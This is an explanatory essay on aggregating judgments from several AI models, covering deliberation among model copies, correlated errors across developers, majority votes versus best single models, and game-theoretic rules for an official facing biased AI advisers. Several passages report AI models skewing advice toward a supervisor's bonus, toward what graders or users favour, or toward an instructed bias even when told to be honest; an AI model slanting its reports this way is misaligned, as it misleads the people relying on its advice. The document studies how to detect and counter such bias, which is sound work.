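Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, had small AI models estimate from photographs how many plastic disks were in a jar. Three copies of a model then exchanged short messages until they agreed on a number. For each of the three models tested, the agreed number was no more accurate than the average of the copies' first estimates. The same was true when the copies rated papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Discussion did improve accuracy in groups of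 three different models.

Discussion can also make copies agree without making them right. Carro and colleagues gave some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 a true background belief and others a false one, then put them on panels of three judges. Judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer 25% of the time during discussion, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%. Forcing a consensus lowered the panels' accuracy from 49% to 44%. Where two of the three judges had started with the true belief, accuracy fell from 93% to 82%.

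Small shifts in opinion can add up over many exchanges. If each round of discussion raises a group's average confidence in a claim by one percentage point, a group that starts at 30% will be certain after 70 rounds, even if no one has found new evidence. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how eight small models changed their confidence in a claim after hearing another's view, then simulated populations of 10,000 agents that followed the measured pattern. With four of the eight models, the population became confident of false claims. Changing which agents talked to each other made almost no difference.

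Checking a few answers may not be enough to reverse a false consensus, because copies that keep reading one another can overwrite the corrections. In *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus*, Gupta (2026) calculated how many checks are needed when 14 of 16 records start out wrong and each update copies the majority of three randomly chosen records. Updates pause while someone checks and corrects randomly chosen records, then resume. After nine checks, fewer than half the records are wrong on average. But a 95% chance that the group eventually settles on the truth requires 23 checks, partly because random checks often pick a record that is already right. Checking each record once would take only 16 checks and correct them all. An official who has verified a repair cost can do better still by giving the correct figure to every copy before they resume their discussion.

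## Does asking a different AI model restore the discipline?

Suppose the official keeps one copy of the AI model and replaces the others with models from different developers. Each developer trains its own weights, so a single policy no longer produces all the reports. But the models may still make the same mistakes and be biased in the same direction.

### How often different models make the same mistake

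In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair, they measured how often the two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another, where most questions have ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

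Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even independent models would share more mistakes than random picking would produce. Comparing pairs of models is more informative. Two models shared more of their mistakes if they had the same developer or architecture, but also if both were accurate, even if they had different developers. The accurate models an official would most like to combine therefore tend to make more of the same errors.

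Different models still share fewer errors than copies of one model do. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) measured an error correlation of 0.68 between copies of one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models of different families. By the formula for the effective number of answers, copies of one model are together worth at most 1.5 independent answers, however many are asked, and models from different families are worth at most 2.1.

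Kohli (2026) found much the same for nine models from seven families in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The models had to say whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Their votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. But the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included many items that had divided those people, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

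A lower correlation can also make surprisingly little difference. Suppose the official relies on a claim about the embankments only if two models both accept it. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the chance that both accept a given false claim is

p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

If two models each have a 20% error rate and the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.36, both are wrong on 9.8% of questions. Reducing r to 0.26 lowers that share to 8.2%. Keeping r at 0.36 and reducing both error rates to 15% lowers it to 6.8%.

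Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) report the two correlations in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They trained simple classifiers to read from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them. With another type, that rate was slightly higher across families.

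The official can catch some shared errors without knowing any answers by also asking both models about the opposite of each claim. If both accept that the north bank is stronger than the south bank and also that it is weaker, they share at least one error. On three of the tests that Gorbett and colleagues ran, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions of this kind were enough to prove that 2% to 11% were false. The check misses any case in which both models accept a false claim and reject its opposite.

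### Questions that every model gets wrong

A vote, or any rule for choosing which model to trust, can only return an answer that at least one model gave. If all the models are wrong on the same share β of the questions, neither method can be right on more than 1 − β of them. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this limit using 67 models from 21 providers.

| Test | Best single model | At least one model right |
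|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (67 models) | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming (18 models) | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice (52 models) | 84.6% | 100% |

The 100% in the last row means little because the questions are multiple choice. With four options per question, 52 models guessing at random would all miss a given question only about once in three million times. When Chen asked 79 of the science questions without the options, there were ten that no model answered correctly.

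The limit for mathematics looks too low. Chen found that all 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 problems from a standard set of 500. But in Liu's experiment, a single model given twelve attempts at each problem correctly answered all but about seven of the 500 at least once. That model was available at the time and could solve at least about ten of Chen's 17 problems, so some of the failures may be marking errors.

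Chen proves that correlations between pairs of models aren't enough to determine β. Suppose models A, B and C answer four yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes follow one of two patterns.

| Question | Wrong in the first pattern | Wrong in the second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | A and B |
| 2 | A | A and C |
| 3 | B | B and C |
| 4 | C | none |

In both patterns, each model gets two questions wrong and each pair shares one mistake, so the error rates and correlations are identical. In the first pattern, all three models get question 1 wrong, so no vote can score above 75%, and a majority vote reaches that limit. In the second, at least one model gets each question right, so the limit is 100%, but the majority is right only on question 4.

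To do better in the second pattern, the official would have to know which model to trust on which question. Chen tried four automatic ways of choosing a model, and none reliably beat always asking the best one. One method used an AI model that read a summary of each model's strengths, and it chose the same model every time.

### When a vote beats a single model

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. The majority vote was right on 84.3%, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

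Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, but that depends on what it is compared with. The vote scored almost ten points above the 15 models' average of 74.6% and beat 11 of them. An official should use the best model if they have tested them, and the majority vote if they would otherwise pick a model blindly.

The vote lost to the best model partly because of shared errors and partly because the models differed in accuracy. If three models are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right only 79% of the time, because the two weaker models can outvote the strong one. If each model is instead right 80% of the time, with errors still independent, the majority is right 90% of the time.

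Liu's more favourable results come from a different comparison. For each problem, Liu took twelve answers from one model, Qwen3-235B, and chose among them in two ways. Self-consistency picked the most common answer. The "jury" had four models from different developers solve the problem separately, then picked the answer they favoured.

| Test | Self-consistency | Jury |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 mathematics (30 problems) | 36.7% | 56.7% |
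| Olympiad problems (674) | 65.4% | 72.6% |
| GPQA Diamond science (198) | 33.3% | 35.9% |

The gap on AIME is six problems, and the gap on GPQA could be due to chance. The jury might also have an advantage because some of its members are better at mathematics than Qwen. But when Liu compared panels of the same size and average accuracy, different models still beat repeated samples of one model by 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME.

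The jury therefore beat one model's agreement with itself, while the Colombian vote lost to the best model available. Liu acknowledges that a jury doesn't beat its strongest member when the members are very unequal. The kind of question matters too. Liu's four models never all gave the same wrong answer on AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, but they did on 3% of GPQA questions and 14% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad test with up to ten options per question.

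Chen's experiments fit this explanation. Across all 455 possible groups of three from a pool of 15 models, a majority vote scored on average 2 points lower than the group's best member on an easier set of questions and 10 points lower on a harder one. When Chen combined only models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three samples of the best one by an average of 2.7 points.

A panel with a low effective number of votes can still be useful. The panel in *SynthAVE* (2026), which checked product data for online shops, had 21 judges combining various models and prompts. They were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel was more accurate than any of its members. Kohli's panel, worth almost as many independent votes, matched its best member on one test and scored 2.5 and 6.5 points below it on two others.

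Different models have a further advantage for numerical estimates, because one may guess too high where another guesses too low. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate the weights of people and objects and the prices of products from photographs. In one example, two models tended to underestimate a person's weight and the third tended to overestimate it, so their errors partly offset each other. The median of one answer from each model did better than any single model, while varying the randomness of a model's answers did not help significantly.

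### Different errors, same bias

Two models can have the same bias even when their errors have a low correlation. Suppose each model reports x + 1/12 plus random noise, and the noise in one is unrelated to the noise in the other. Their errors have a correlation of zero, because correlation ignores the constant bias of 1/12.

Two models with opposed biases can also have perfectly correlated errors. This happens, for example, if one reports x + 1/12 + e and the other reports x − 1/12 + e, where e is a misreading they share. Averaging their reports removes the bias but leaves the misreading. An official who chooses models for their low error correlation may therefore end up with two that are both biased toward overspending.

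Models from different developers may well lean the same way. Developers that train on users' ratings all reward answers that users like, so an official who seems to hope for a large budget may push every model towards a larger one. In So and Imas's experiment, five of the eight models significantly favoured the supervisor's bonus. Reward during training could also teach models from several developers to give the answers favoured by whatever grades them.

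If the bias comes from the prompt, changing the model won't remove it. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested models from several developers, and all of them added the bias they were given to the true figure, whether they were told to maximise their own payoff or to be honest. If the contractor's software gives every model the same instructions, the official may get the same bias from each developer's model.

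Competition between developers could help if their biases differ. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a doctor who consults several AI models, each favouring the drugs of the company behind it. None of the models shares the doctor's goal, but if every drug company has a model, their brand preferences cancel out on average. The researchers prove that a user can do about as well as with a perfectly aligned model if some weighted average of the models' objectives is close to the user's own and some further conditions hold.

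In the flood-defence example, biases of 1/12 and −1/12 meet this requirement. The average of the two models' losses is

½(a − x − 1/12)² + ½(a − x + 1/12)² = (a − x)² + 1/144,

which is the official's loss plus a constant. Biases of 1/12 and 1/40 don't meet it, because every weighted average of those two objectives still favours overspending by at least 1/40.

Collina and colleagues suggest that the requirement could also hold if developers all aim at the user's goal but err in random directions, since enough such errors would surround the goal. That is a reasonable hope for accidental differences, but not for a bias that similar training gives every model. Their result also assumes that, unlike in cheap talk, each developer commits in advance to how its model will respond in any conversation, and that the user knows these rules. Releasing a model with fixed weights is such a commitment,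 but the official rarely knows how the model will respond.

### When the official doesn't know the biases

The official might have two models with usefully different biases but not know what those biases are. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, studied how much of this uncertainty is compatible with full revelation. In their game, two advisers report at the same time. The decision maker knows only the range of directions in which each adviser might be biased, and the biases can be of any size.

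When the decision is a single number, not knowing the size of each model's bias does no harm if both are known to lean towards overspending. The official can act on the lower report, as with the model and the consultant. But being unsure of the direction of even one model's bias rules out full revelation. Suppose the first model might lean towards a share above or below the right one, while the second always leans above it. The first reports 0.50 and the second 0.55. If the first report is false, the right share is 0.55, and only a decision of exactly 0.55 is certain not to reward the false report, since any other figure might suit the first model's bias better. But the official is then following the second model, which can exaggerate freely.

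An official who knew that both biases were small could still deter lies, but only with the extreme penalties that laboratory participants were reluctant to impose.

The official can tolerate more uncertainty about the directions of the experts' biases when the decision has two parts. Battaglini's construction requires that the biases be linearly independent and that the official know their directions. Meyer and colleagues replace it with a "min rule" that works for a range of directions.

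Suppose each model's bias lies between the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2), so that for every £1 million it adds to the wall budget, w, it adds between £0.5 million and £2 million to the pump budget, p. The official calculates 2w + p and w + 2p from each report and uses the lower value of each. If the right budgets are w = 10 and p = 6, an honest report gives 26 and 22. If the other model reports (12, 7), its values are 31 and 26, so the official uses the honest values and arrives at (10, 6). When one report is honest, a false report from the other model can only lower the two values or leave them unchanged, and lowering either one makes the decision worse for any model whose bias is in this range. Two reports that differ slightly also lead to a decision close to both, so small mistakes have little effect.

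The rule can fail if the law limits which budgets are possible. Suppose the two budgets must add up to at least 16, and the models report (10, 6) and (9, 7). The lower values are 25 and 22, which give w = 9.33 and p = 6.33, a total of only 15.67. Meyer and colleagues proved that when the min rule produces an impossible decision in a two-part problem such as this, no other rule that treats the two advisers alike can achieve full revelation. A maximum total would not cause this problem here, because the rule only moves the decision towards lower spending. But if either model could be biased in any direction, full revelation would again be impossible.

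So the official needs to rule out some directions of bias, but doesn't need to know how biased the models are. A developer's name is a poor guide to the direction of a model's bias. Comparing each model's past advice with decisions that turned out well would be better, provided the model, the prompt and the kind of question stay the same.

Even if such tests show that both models lean towards overspending, pairing them can be better than using two copies of the more biased one. If both exaggerate, the lower of their two reports is too high by only the smaller bias.
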